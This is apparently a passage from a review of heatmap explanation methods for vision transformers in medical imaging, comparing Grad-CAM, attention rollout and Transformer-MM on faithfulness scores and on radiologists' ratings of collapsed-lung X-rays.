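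Scores depended on the class as much as on the method. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.22 on healthy lungs and 0.20 on other infections, but only 0.07 on COVID-19. A comparison of networks could therefore give a different result with another mix of patients.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* compares four pretrained transformers on pictures of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. These are the blood cell results for Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout:

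| Network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, rollout | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

With Grad-CAM, the deletion score (lower is better) ranges from 0.27 for DINO to 0.82 for Swin. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM consistently beats rollout, but in its results rollout has the better deletion score on ViT and Swin. DINO and ViT have the same basic design, so pretraining may explain much of the gap between them. Size could also contribute, because the DINO network was a small model and the ViT was a base-sized one.

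DINO also had the best Grad-CAM scores on the ultrasound scans, but its accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 87.2% for ViT and 89.7% for Swin.

### Heatmaps in front of radiologists

Wollek and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped doctors. Three radiologists, from a first-year trainee to a specialist with over ten years' experience, looked for collapsed lungs on 160 X-rays. They saw each X-ray first with the transformer's prediction and then again with a heatmap. Seventy of the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and 70 from Transformer-MM, which weights attention by gradients. The other 20 were random maps or maps drawn from the true outlines.

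The radiologists judged the Transformer-MM maps useful in 99 of 210 ratings (47%) and the Grad-CAM maps in 82 of 210 (39%). This gap is less than two standard errors, even if one treats all the ratings as independent. Most of the gap came from X-rays that the transformer had misclassified, for which the radiologists judged the Transformer-MM maps useful in 41 of 90 ratings and the Grad-CAM maps in 27 of 90. When the prediction was correct, the two methods were almost level, at 58 and 55 out of 120.

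The maps had very little effect on diagnosis. With Transformer-MM maps, the radiologists correctly identified 86 of 135 collapsed lungs, compared with 83 before they saw the maps. Grad-CAM maps brought no improvement. The radiologists always viewed the X-ray without a map first, so the three extra cases could be due to a second look at the X-ray.

Transformer-MM also did better on faithfulness. Wollek and colleagues replaced the most important patches with patches from an image that the network had classified as showing no collapsed lung. On one of the collections, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.04 for Transformer-MM and 0.12 for Grad-CAM.

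However, both kinds of map came from the same transformer. Wollek and colleagues also trained a DenseNet-121, but they compared only its classification accuracy and did not show the radiologists any heatmaps from it. Their study therefore supports using Transformer-MM instead of Grad-CAM on a transformer, but it does not test whether doctors would prefer a transformer's heatmaps to a convolutional network's.

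Heatmaps that overlapped the disease did not always get good ratings either. When the transformer had missed a collapsed lung, the radiologists rated maps drawn from the true outline as useful in only 4 of 30 cases. In a discussion afterwards, they said the heatmaps had helped them recognise the network's weaknesses, such as its reliance on chest tubes.
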